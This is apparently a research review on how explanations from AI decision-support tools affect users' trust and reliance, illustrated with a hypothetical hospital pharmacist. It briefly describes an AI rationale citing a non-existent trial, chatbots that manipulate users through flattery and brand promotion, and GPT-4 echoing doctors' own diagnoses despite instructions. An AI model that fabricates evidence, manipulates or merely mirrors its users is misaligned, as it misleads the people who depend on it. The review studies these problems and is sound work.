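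The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the direct and indirect effects of finding the AI transparent. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one (a direct effect of −0.255). But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these beliefs were associated with more such switches (indirect effects of 0.211 and 0.217). The three effects sum to 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent were misled more often overall.

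These figures do not show that the charts misled anyone. The researchers assigned only the charts at random. Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so someone who had followed its advice might have called it competent to justify that choice. The link between the charts and harmful switches was weak and could be due to chance.

Readers do seem to take flaws into account when they can see them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which Kim and colleagues varied the explanations from a fictional model, Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people over-relied less when an incorrect explanation contradicted itself. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants reported using logical fallacies in an explanation to judge how trustworthy the AI's decision was.

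### An expert who skips the explanation

Suppose the pharmacist looked up the patient's latest results before opening the tool, saw that the kidney clearance was 42, and decided to reject the prescription. The tool also recommends "reject", and she moves on without reading the chart. This meets the definition of skipping, but she already had good grounds for her decision and little reason to think the chart would change it.

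The intensive-care doctors who compared the AI's dose with their own were in a similar position. The participant in the think-aloud study who felt that the explanation would not add anything new may have been too. That feeling may have been an accurate judgement of the explanation, although Naiseh and colleagues treat it as a lack of curiosity.

This defence works only if the pharmacist reached her decision independently. If she sees "reject" first and then finds she agrees, the tool may have influenced her. Her check must also cover what matters. She might be right about the dose and still miss a drug interaction she would have seen in the chart.

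Skipping an explanation should be judged by whether the user had good grounds to skip it, not by how the case turns out. Fok and Weld make a similar point about reliance. They imagine an AI that is right 99.999% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time. It is plainly sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but under the usual definition this counts as over-reliance if the AI is wrong. They prefer to judge reliance by strategy, so that following the AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By the same standard, a pharmacist who had good grounds to skip an explanation did not make an error just because that explanation would have revealed a problem.

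However, when she decides whether to skip an explanation, she must also consider the risk to the patient, which can make reading worthwhile even if it rarely reveals a mistake. But if the hospital expects her to screen prescriptions faster than anyone could read the explanations, the hospital has largely made that decision for her.

### A careful reader misled by the explanation

Now suppose the tool recommends "confirm" and gives a written rationale, which says that a recent trial found this dose safe for patients with a clearance of 42. The rationale describes the trial in convincing detail, but no such trial exists. The pharmacist reads all of it, understands it and confirms the prescription.

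Her conclusion follows from what the rationale states, though a researcher might count this as misapplying because she engaged with the rationale and made a wrong decision. Someone who had skipped the rationale and relied on the hospital's dosing guideline would have done better.

She may still have made a different error. If the guideline clearly rules out the dose, she should have questioned a rationale that contradicted it. If the rationale came with a link, she could have opened it and found that the trial was missing. But these are failures to check the explanation against another source, and it matters whether she had the time and means to check.

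Careful reading can also lead someone to reject good advice. Suppose the tool rightly recommends "reject" because of a drug interaction, but its explanation names the wrong drug. A pharmacist who notices the mistake has a reason to doubt the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and vice versa. A reader who judges the explanation correctly may therefore still be wrong about the recommendation.

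### Errors as products of design

Researchers who study accidents have long argued against blaming only the person who made the last mistake. *Understanding models of error and how they apply in clinical practice*, an article for pharmacy staff, contrasts a person-centred approach, which attributes errors to human weakness, with a system-focused one. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to develop this distinction, used the term "latent conditions" for the weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system. These may go unnoticed for years until they combine with someone's slip to cause an accident.

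Suppose the pharmacist confirms an unsafe prescription because she did not notice that the kidney result in the explanation was three months old. In a person-centred inquiry, investigators would conclude that she was careless and send her on a course. In a system-focused inquiry, they would ask why the tool used an old result, why the date was in small print and how many prescriptions she had to check that hour. These questions are more useful for prevention because the next pharmacist will see the same screen.

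Don Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, makes a similar argument about everyday objects. If people keep pushing a door they need to pull, the designer should change the handle. Skipping and misapplying occurred with all five types of explanation, which could support the same conclusion, although a few careless participants could also have produced this pattern.

Naiseh and colleagues could reply that they named the behaviour to change the design. Designers who know only that trust was badly calibrated have little idea what to change. If they know that users skip long explanations, they can put the decisive fact first, and if they know that users misread confidence scores, they can change how the scores look. The paper uses its findings this way: it recommends working with doctors to design explanations around their tasks, and doesn't suggest disciplining anyone.

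This is a good defence of recording what users do, but it does not justify the paper's claim that users' errors were the main source of poor calibration. The causes the paper lists include redundant information and missing context, which are faults in the explanation. The term "failures in using explanations" would have been just as useful to designers without implying who was at fault.

The wording matters because people outside research also use the word "error". Matschak and colleagues point out that current legal systems do not recognise AI as able to bear legal responsibility. If a patient is harmed, a hospital that regards skipping as the user's error may not look for causes beyond the pharmacist.

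### Whether calibration should remain the goal

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* lists the belief that explanations can calibrate users' trust as one of five false assumptions in the field. Part of its evidence is a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

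The paper proposes that experts test AI systems and certify how well they perform, so that users do not have to understand how the systems work. It compares this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades because trials showed that it works, although scientists still do not fully understand how.

Certification would help a hospital decide whether to buy a prescription tool, but the pharmacist would still need to know when to reject its advice. The paper partly accepts this, since it also calls for safeguards that make users check individual recommendations. It therefore objects to relying on explanations to calibrate trust, not to the goal of calibrating it.

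The case for keeping calibration as a goal rests on the experiments where explanations worked, such as those with hard mazes and law school logic questions. These experiments show that explanations can calibrate trust, but they do not justify assuming that a bar chart in a prescription tool will do so. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions on average.

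Guo and colleagues suggest a way to test the assumption for a particular tool. A hospital would first estimate how much decisions could improve if someone made perfect use of the facts about each patient, and then how much of that improvement its pharmacists already achieve without explanations. If a worthwhile gap remained, the hospital would run a trial in which some pharmacists saw explanations and others did not. Each explanation would then have to achieve calibration in practice, though a hospital could still keep one that failed and use it for other purposes, such as auditing the tool.

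### When "error" is the right word

Skipping is an error when the user had good reason to expect that the explanation could change the decision, had time to read it and had no equally good check of her own. Misapplying is an error when the explanation, together with other information available to the user, supports a different conclusion from the one she drew. Both should be judged by what she could have known at the time.

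The word "competent" also needs a realistic standard. For accident investigations, Reason recommends the psychologist Neil Johnston's substitution test, in which the investigator considers whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If most colleagues would have, blaming the individual makes little sense, and the investigator should look at the design or the working conditions.

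The participant who called 44% certainty a good value probably made an error, because most pharmacists who stopped to think would realise that such a recommendation was more likely to be wrong than right. By contrast, the nurses and ward managers misread the shaded band around a forecast so often that a colleague in the place of any one of them would probably have misread it too.

Whether skipping an explanation is the user's error can depend on how much time the rota allows. A pharmacist who has five minutes for each prescription and skips an explanation warning that the kidney result is out of date has made an error. If she has only 30 seconds and the explanation takes 40 to read, skipping it may not be her error, since her colleagues would have done the same.

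## Interface constraints that slow users down or make them think

Interface constraints limit what users can do or when they can do it. For example, a hospital that cannot give its pharmacists more time might lock the AI tool's "confirm" button for ten seconds, or require pharmacists to enter their own decision before the recommendation appears.

Friction is a deliberate obstacle or delay that makes the user slow down. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* (La Rosa and Beretta, 2025) distinguishes it from poor usability because the designer adds it to encourage reflection. A nudge steers people by how an interface presents their options, but leaves all the options open. Moving a drug interaction to the top of a chart is a nudge that adds no friction.

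A cognitive forcing function slows users down to make them think before accepting a recommendation. Before AI tools arrived, doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs (pauses to reconsider a diagnosis) for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about reasoning errors in advance.

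### What a delay can do

A forced delay targets skipping by removing most of the time it saves. In the earlier example, the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and its explanation takes 40 seconds to read and reveals 30% of errors. Reading was therefore worthwhile only if an error was worse than losing 44 minutes of work. If the tool makes the pharmacist wait 30 seconds, reading takes only ten seconds more, and the threshold falls to 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.3) = 667 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

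This assumes that she can't do anything else while she waits. If she can use the 30 seconds to answer a colleague's question, reading the explanation still takes time away from other work.

A delay alone does not help users who misread an explanation. A pharmacist who thinks 44% certainty is a good value will still think so half a minute later, and one who is looking for support for her first view will have more time to find it. To catch a misreading, a constraint has to make the user use the explanation, for example by answering a question that someone who misread it would get wrong.

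The delay also applies to every case. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 prescriptions takes 50 minutes, and with this tool 95 of those waits would be for correct recommendations.

### What doctors wanted from explanations

For the second half of *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh and colleagues ran a co-design study, in which future users help to design a product. They recruited eight doctors but no pharmacists. None of the doctors had taken part in the think-aloud study. They met online in two groups of four, for about two hours each. In each session, a researcher described the errors from the think-aloud study. The doctors then discussed the prescription tool, spent 40 minutes sketching their own versions of its explanations, and presented the sketches to one another.

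Most of the sketches would make explanations quicker to read. Six doctors grouped related facts, so that everything about a patient's smoking, for example, could count as one factor. One drew an explanation in two layers, with a short written summary above the full local and counterfactual explanations. Two wanted to see only the factors with at least 15% influence. Doctors also asked for dates on past cases and a notice when information was missing from the patient's profile.

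These ideas address causes of skipping, but some could increase misapplying. In the cisplatin chart described earlier, the weak kidney result added 25 points towards "reject" and the normal blood count subtracted 15. Grouping the two as "blood tests" would produce a single bar of 10 points, a third as long as the antibiotic's. The pharmacist would have less to read, but also less reason to check whether the kidney result was current.

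Layered explanations keep the detail available, but a busy user may never read past the summary. Naiseh and colleagues leave open whether stopping there is a failure of calibration. An experienced doctor may need only the summary for a familiar case.

### Five design principles

The researchers drew five principles from the two halves of their study. The first, engagement, means making people want to read the explanation. Its techniques include grouping, layering and messages such as "several experts have used the explanation to judge the AI recommendation". In earlier research, telling people that others had changed their passwords made them more likely to change their own. Naiseh and colleagues warn that a badly worded message could make users more inclined to follow the recommendation, instead of using the explanation as the experts did.

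The second principle is to challenge habits. The researchers cite an experiment in which people had more trouble noticing changes in faces they had seen many times in photographs. They suggest teaching users what explanations are for, or changing the structure of the interface. They also hypothesize that shuffling the options on the screen could interrupt automatic choices.

Naiseh and colleagues want tools to adapt to users who keep skipping explanations, but they don't propose changing the layout whenever a user agrees with the tool too often. Frequent agreement would be a poor trigger because the user may be right to agree. If a tool is right 95% of the time, there is a 21% chance that it will be right 30 times in a row (0.95³⁰), and a pharmacist with perfect judgement would then agree with it all 30 times. Moving the "confirm" and "reject" buttons could also make her press the wrong one.

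Attention guidance, the third principle, uses colours, arrows and similar cues to direct users to the relevant parts of an explanation. Three doctors coloured facts green if they supported the recommendation and red if they counted against it. This could mislead a hurried reader when the tool recommends "reject", because the weak kidney result would be green, which the reader might take to mean safe.

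The fourth principle, friction, is meant for people who see explanations as an impediment to finishing their task. The researchers suggest warning users who have spent very little time on the explanation, and adding steps before the final decision that present the explanation in stages. The doctors tended to want the opposite, since many of their ideas would have helped them finish sooner. A timer also cannot distinguish an expert who takes in a familiar chart in three seconds from someone who ignored it.

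The fifth principle, training, is most clearly aimed at misapplying. Naiseh and colleagues recommend teaching users to interpret explanations before they start using a tool, and letting them take notes and compare explanations as they go. A short briefing would probably not be enough, because participants in the think-aloud study misread importance charts even after a presentation with examples.

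The co-design study proposed these devices but did not test them. A follow-up, *Nudging through Friction* (Naiseh, Al-Mansoori and colleagues, 2021), presented a preliminary study of whether friction can help users calibrate their trust. A different team ran the main early trial of forcing functions.

### The main trial of forcing functions

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement that was low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, and it chose the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the other cases, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

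The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. An attentive user could therefore catch a mistake by noticing, for instance, that rice was on the plate but not on the list. Many real explanations make errors much harder to see.

In the two plain designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

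- On demand: participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Own answer first: participants made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- Wait: participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Some participants also worked without AI. Each person used two designs and judged 12 meals with each, not counting practice. The AI was wrong about three of the 12.

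| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best swap | 17% | 35% | 33% |

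Forcing reduced over-reliance in the first step from 64% to 48%. For the whole decision, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals, which is surprising if it helped people with the AI's mistakes. The likely reason is that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. Three quarters of the suggestions removed the right ingredient, so:

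accuracy on all meals = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

When the AI was right, accuracy was about (56 − 2) ÷ 0.75 = 72% with plain explanations and (57 − 6.75) ÷ 0.75 = 67% with forcing. These are rough estimates from adjusted averages, and the difference may be due to chance. Still, forcing seems to have made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, including correct ones. That would be a sensible tradeoff if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with chemotherapy.

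It is also unclear whether forcing made anyone read the explanations, because Buçinca and colleagues measured people's choices and opinions, not their reading. The on-demand design could even have increased skipping, since someone who never clicked the button saw neither the suggestion nor the explanation and could not over-rely on the AI. People who gave their own answer first may have done better by keeping it, much as the intensive-care doctors compared the AI's dose with their own. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the trial does not show which one a hospital should choose.

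### Who benefits, and who likes it

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes consistent evidence that people with high scores look for more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues used four questions from the standard questionnaire to divide participants into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half.

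The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped the high half, and worried that it could widen the gap between the two halves. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. Success at the full swap rose from 2% to 11% in the high half but only from 3% to 6% in the low half, and the smaller rise could be chance. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half does not establish that the two gains differ.

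People who enjoy thinking were not more resistant to the AI's errors either. With plain explanations, the half who enjoyed thinking more removed the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half. The half who enjoyed thinking less made more mistakes of their own but did not spot more errors.

Dislike of forcing functions, a finding often attributed to the trial, also appeared mainly in the high half. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would like to use the system frequently. Ratings averaged 3.78 for the plain designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs, a difference that could be due to chance. In the high half, which seemed to gain most from forcing, the average fell significantly, from 3.75 to 3.44, while in the low half it rose slightly. Across the sample, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital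 that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey might choose badly.

A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals to tolerate friction in high-stakes work, but says people typically abandon demanding systems when making routine decisions. Prescription screening is both high-stakes and routine, so it is unclear which prediction applies.

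### Making people work on the content

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tried to make people think about the explanation itself by giving them only part of it and leaving them to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

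Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, note that showing the complete solution worked even better. This fits the earlier maze experiments, in which explanations helped most when they were easy to check, because a partial explanation gives the user less to check. The pharmacist also can fill a gap only with what she already knows. She will probably think of a familiar kidney risk if the tool leaves it out, but she may never consider a rare drug interaction that it omits.

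A second approach is to ask users questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on the plans that an AI shows users before it starts a task. In their experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. One group was asked to identify assumptions behind the plan. Another was asked to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none. Participants then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use.

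The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions gave no further benefit and may have done harm. Users still found the "what if" question more helpful. As in the trial with meals, users' opinions did not reliably indicate which design best reduced over-reliance.

For the pharmacist, the plan might start by fetching the latest kidney result and recalculating the dose. If she has to name an assumption, she may notice that the plan depends on that result being recent. The "what if" question might lead her to consider a different dose formula without questioning the result. This may be why asking for an assumption worked better, since a wrong plan often depends on something it doesn't state. Both questions are also hard to answer without reading the plan, so such questions can both discourage skipping and prompt users to examine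 the content.

An interface could also present the case for each answer. La Rosa and Beretta describe "judicial" designs, in which one or more AI systems defend opposing options, and cite a study that supports these designs. Such a design should help counter confirmatory search because it would show a pharmacist who favours "confirm" a full argument for "reject", although she could still read only the side she agreed with.

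### Two studies where forcing did not help

Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric care, with 373 participants. This task is closer to a hospital's concerns than swapping ingredients in a meal. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Bias may be harder to catch than a missing ingredient. If a tool slightly overrates the danger from certain patients, the pattern appears only across many cases, so thinking harder about one patient may not expose it.

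Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing with an animated dog in the browser that monitored chatbot conversations for manipulation, such as flattery or undue promotion of a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Some saw a warning when the program detected manipulation, and others had a briefing beforehand. Half of each group also had to respond to the program's prompts, while the rest only read them. A control group had no help.

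Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Timely warnings reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. Requiring a response therefore added no detectable benefit, but the study does not show that it weakened the warning. Neither version of the briefing made a significant difference.

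Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, but the plain warnings still changed what people did. The study was about manipulation, and its warnings were separate from any explanation of the chatbot's advice, but it gives a reason to try a well-timed warning before a compulsory task. The pharmacist, for example, could be shown the note "this kidney result is three months old", which would be more specific than a warning that she has read too quickly.

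### Reactance, fatigue and habituation

Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that friction may cause reactance and lead users to reject the tool altogether. Buçinca and colleagues included the on-demand design partly because earlier research had found that unwanted advice can trigger reactance when it contradicts a person's first idea.

Participants did not rate the on-demand design significantly better than the 30-second wait, so the trial showed little sign of reactance. But the message told them that the AI was processing the image, which made the delay look technically necessary. A pharmacist who knew that her hospital had added the wait on purpose might resent it more. The study also took only about 15 minutes, and a wait that people tolerate for a dozen meals may be harder to accept with every prescription for a year.

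Fatigue could make cognitive forcing less effective over a shift. A pharmacist who has to write a reason for each of 60 decisions may write only "agree" for the later ones. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions alert fatigue among physicians, and research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. Forcing could have this effect if completing a compulsory step makes people feel they have checked the recommendation even when they haven't.

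People can also get used to the constraint. Research on computer security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, found that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it, though changing its appearance slows the decline. People also tend to disregard a warning that interrupts another task, but much less often when it appears at a quieter moment. But warnings that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

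The warning that Naiseh and colleagues propose for very short reading times could therefore lose its effect. For example, a pharmacist who sees it whenever she reads for less than ten seconds may learn to leave the explanation open slightly longer without reading it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose the tool makes five errors in 100 prescriptions, and four of them are among the 20 prescriptions where its confidence is lowest. A 30-second wait for each of those 20 would take ten minutes in total, compared with 50 minutes for all 100. If the pharmacist read only those 20 explanations, she would catch an average of 1.2 errors, compared with 1.5 if she read all 100.

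That looks worthwhile, but it requires confidence scores that identify most of the errors. It also leaves her less protected against the fifth error than before, because once she has learned that the tool slows her down when there is doubt, she may take the lack of a delay as a sign that a recommendation is safe.

### An alert that delayed treatment

Most of these drawbacks inconvenience the user, but a constraint can also harm the patient, as happened in a randomised trial by Strom and colleagues (2010). They tested a prescribing alert that was nearly a "hard stop" (a block the prescriber cannot override). It was meant to keep doctors from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the two can cause dangerous bleeding.

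The researchers stopped the trial early because of delays to treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, reports that the alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment. *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*, another review, says the delays occurred because the alert led doctors not to prescribe the drugs.

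The alert enforced a sound general rule, but four patients needed the treatment despite the interaction, and the right decision for them was to override the alert. By making that difficult, the hospital in effect required its doctors to over-rely on the rule. Anyone who judged the alert only by how many orders it prevented would have counted these four patients as successes too.

This result was unusual. The 2025 review covered 69 studies of prescribing alerts and prompts, and almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. In one other worrying case, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Neither alert was an AI recommendation with an explanation, so the evidence applies to AI tools only by analogy.

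A 30-second wait is much milder than a near-hard stop. It would rarely matter for planned chemotherapy, but it might in an emergency. La Rosa and Beretta warn that delays and compulsory first answers may be ineffective or counterproductive when time is critical. An override for urgent cases is an obvious safeguard, but if it is easy to use, busy staff may use it for ordinary cases too. A hospital could record each override and review the reasons, which would keep the override available while discouraging routine use.

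### Evidence against each error

The experiments mostly measured people's decisions, so they give better evidence about over-reliance than about skipping or misapplying explanations. The table shows which error each constraint mainly targets and how much it has been tested.

| Device | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, answering first or asking for help | Skipping | Reduced over-reliance in choosing an ingredient, with no gain in overall accuracy; three forcing interventions failed in psychiatric decisions |
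| Partial explanation | Skipping | Less over-reliance than with no explanation, but more than with a full one |
| Question about a plan's assumptions | Both errors | Reduced over-reliance in writing tasks |
| Warning after a very short reading time | Skipping | Proposal; related evidence from security warnings |
| Explanation spread over extra steps | Skipping | Proposal |
| Grouped or layered explanation | Skipping | Proposal from doctors' sketches |
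| Shuffled options | Habit, a form of misapplying | Hypothesis |
| Colours and other visual cues | Both errors | Proposal from doctors' sketches |

The evidence that interface constraints reduce misapplying is weaker than the evidence that they reduce skipping. The question about assumptions is the most promising constraint against misapplying, but Ghosh and colleagues tested it on plans for writing, where users can judge the result by reading the draft. A pharmacist who misunderstands a chart may have no later chance to notice the mistake. To find out whether a constraint prevents misreading, researchers would have to ask users what the explanation meant as well as record whether they followed the recommendation.

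## Where and when to show the explanation in the workflow

A designer can move the explanation to a point in the pharmacist's work where she has a reason to read it, instead of slowing her down. Naiseh and colleagues suggested this after seeing participants skip explanations that got in the way of the task. They inferred that people would skip fewer explanations that fitted the task's workflow.

Naiseh and colleagues did not test this idea, because every participant in their study saw the explanation with the recommendation. In the co-design sessions, they discussed with doctors how to embed explanations in the doctors' work, but the sessions produced sketches rather than measurements.

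The inference also applies to only some causes of skipping. Moving an explanation does not help if the pharmacist already knows its content. Even if she reads it there, she may misapply it.

### Before the first prescription

Onboarding teaches users about a tool before they start using it. It adds no time to any prescription and could correct a misreading before the pharmacist repeats it every day. Naiseh and colleagues suggested video tutorials or answers to common questions. They cited a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues of what medical practitioners need to learn when they start using a tool that predicts cancer.

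The preregistered skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues compared five versions of onboarding. All 418 participants read about the AI and its overall accuracy. One group then saw no example predictions, another saw two confident ones, a third saw two uncertain ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

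Participants then rated their trust in each of 15 predictions and estimated how accurate each one was. The researchers compared both with six measures of the AI's performance. Trust calibration differed on three of the six measures between people who had learned about the limitation and people who had seen no examples. Calibration of estimated accuracy differed on four. The two groups' calibration on a questionnaire about the AI as a whole did not reliably differ after the researchers accounted for individual differences.

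Comparing the fourth and fifth groups is the fairest test of the warning, since both saw the same kinds of example. The two groups did not reliably differ, so the effect may have come from the examples and the warning together. The experiment also measured only self-reported trust, not whether people would have followed the AI.

Onboarding explained about 3% of the variation in case-by-case calibration, while the set of 15 cases a person saw explained over 30%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of the AI's work matters more than what people learn beforehand. But part of this gap comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people whose cases the AI got right 70% of the time would count as perfectly calibrated, while people whose cases it got right 90% of the time would be off by 20 points. The set of cases explained only 6% to 7% of the variation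 in the trust ratings themselves.

Participants' calibration did not improve with experience, perhaps because they never learned which predictions were right. A pharmacist may have the same problem, because she might not hear for weeks, if at all, that she wrongly confirmed a prescription. Onboarding could give her practice prescriptions with the correct answers. It could also teach her about a limitation she can act on, for example that the tool uses the last kidney result on file even when it is months old.

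### Before the recommendation

People often give too much weight to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the tool recommends "reject" before the pharmacist has looked at the patient's record, she may read both the record and the explanation as support for rejecting. To prevent this, the tool could ask for her judgement first, or show the explanation before the recommendation.

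Asking for the user's answer first is one of the forcing functions from the trial with meals. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested the same sequence with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers. The AI gave a percentage for each finding and added a red flag if it was 60% or more.

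The flag allowed a test of anchoring. A finding at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one at 61%, so radiologists who used only the percentages would treat the two alike. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of findings just below the flag's threshold as present and 48% of those just above it, a difference of 28 points. For radiologists who made their own judgment first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a difference of 15 points.

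Judging first made radiologists agree with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom dispute, radiologists who judged first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the other group. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others, a difference too small for the study to detect.

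The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The published figures suggest that this caution was not justified, because the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was right on 94% of all findings, compared with 90% for the radiologists. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement. To end up four percentage points more accurate, the AI must have been right and the radiologists wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%.

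People who judged first seem to have been less influenced by the AI's answer but still attached to their own. The AI showed only a percentage and a flag. A good explanation might have helped, because users have a strong reason to read one when they disagree with the AI.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first did not take longer. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could have missed a real difference.

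Doctors were more willing to revise their answers in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues). Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 consulted the AI before answering. The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI produced its own analysis, followed by a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis.

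Doctors scored 75% on average with ordinary sources and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who consulted it first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who consulted the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anchoring on its answers did little harm in these cases.

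When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have revised more than the radiologists because the AI gave reasons and criticised their answers. Adding a test to a list of next steps is also easier than reversing a yes-or-no judgement.

The order also affected the AI. The researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A pharmacist who tells a chatbot that she favours "confirm" may therefore get her own view back as a second opinion, with a fluent rationale. The software could prevent this by storing her answer and withholding it from the model until the model has given its own.

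Anchoring also gets stronger when people are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with their AI-assisted ones. On average, the assisted estimates were about halfway between the expert's own and the AI's. In a statistical model, the AI's advice had a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Moving halfway towards advice can be sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are, but the pharmacist has no reason to think the tool becomes more accurate during a busy shift.

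Showing the explanation first without revealing the recommendation can be difficult. An importance chart, for example, reveals it if the longest bars point towards "reject". Similar past cases or a dated list of test results would leave the pharmacist more to decide for herself.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, offer indirect evidence on this sequence. They asked 278 people to judge four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each step. The summary swayed people more when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People also tended to underestimate how much the summary had influenced them.

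This suggests that a tool for summarizing a patient's record should show the underlying results before the summary. The analogy is loose, though, because the experiment measured opinions of products. Such opinions have no right answer, so the experiment shows which source influenced people more but not which order led to better decisions.

### Beside the recommendation

An explanation beside the recommendation is convenient to read, but it draws attention away from the patient's record. In the nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues, participants who had explanations looked longer at the explanation area and less at the shift plan. Four participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but acceptance did not change significantly.

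A designer could instead put the evidence beside the recommendation. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. They saw an AI's verdict and its level of certainty, along with two boxes in the same window that opened to show the documents the AI had used. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Instead of an explanation, the third group saw a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this study, so the two publications are a single piece of evidence.

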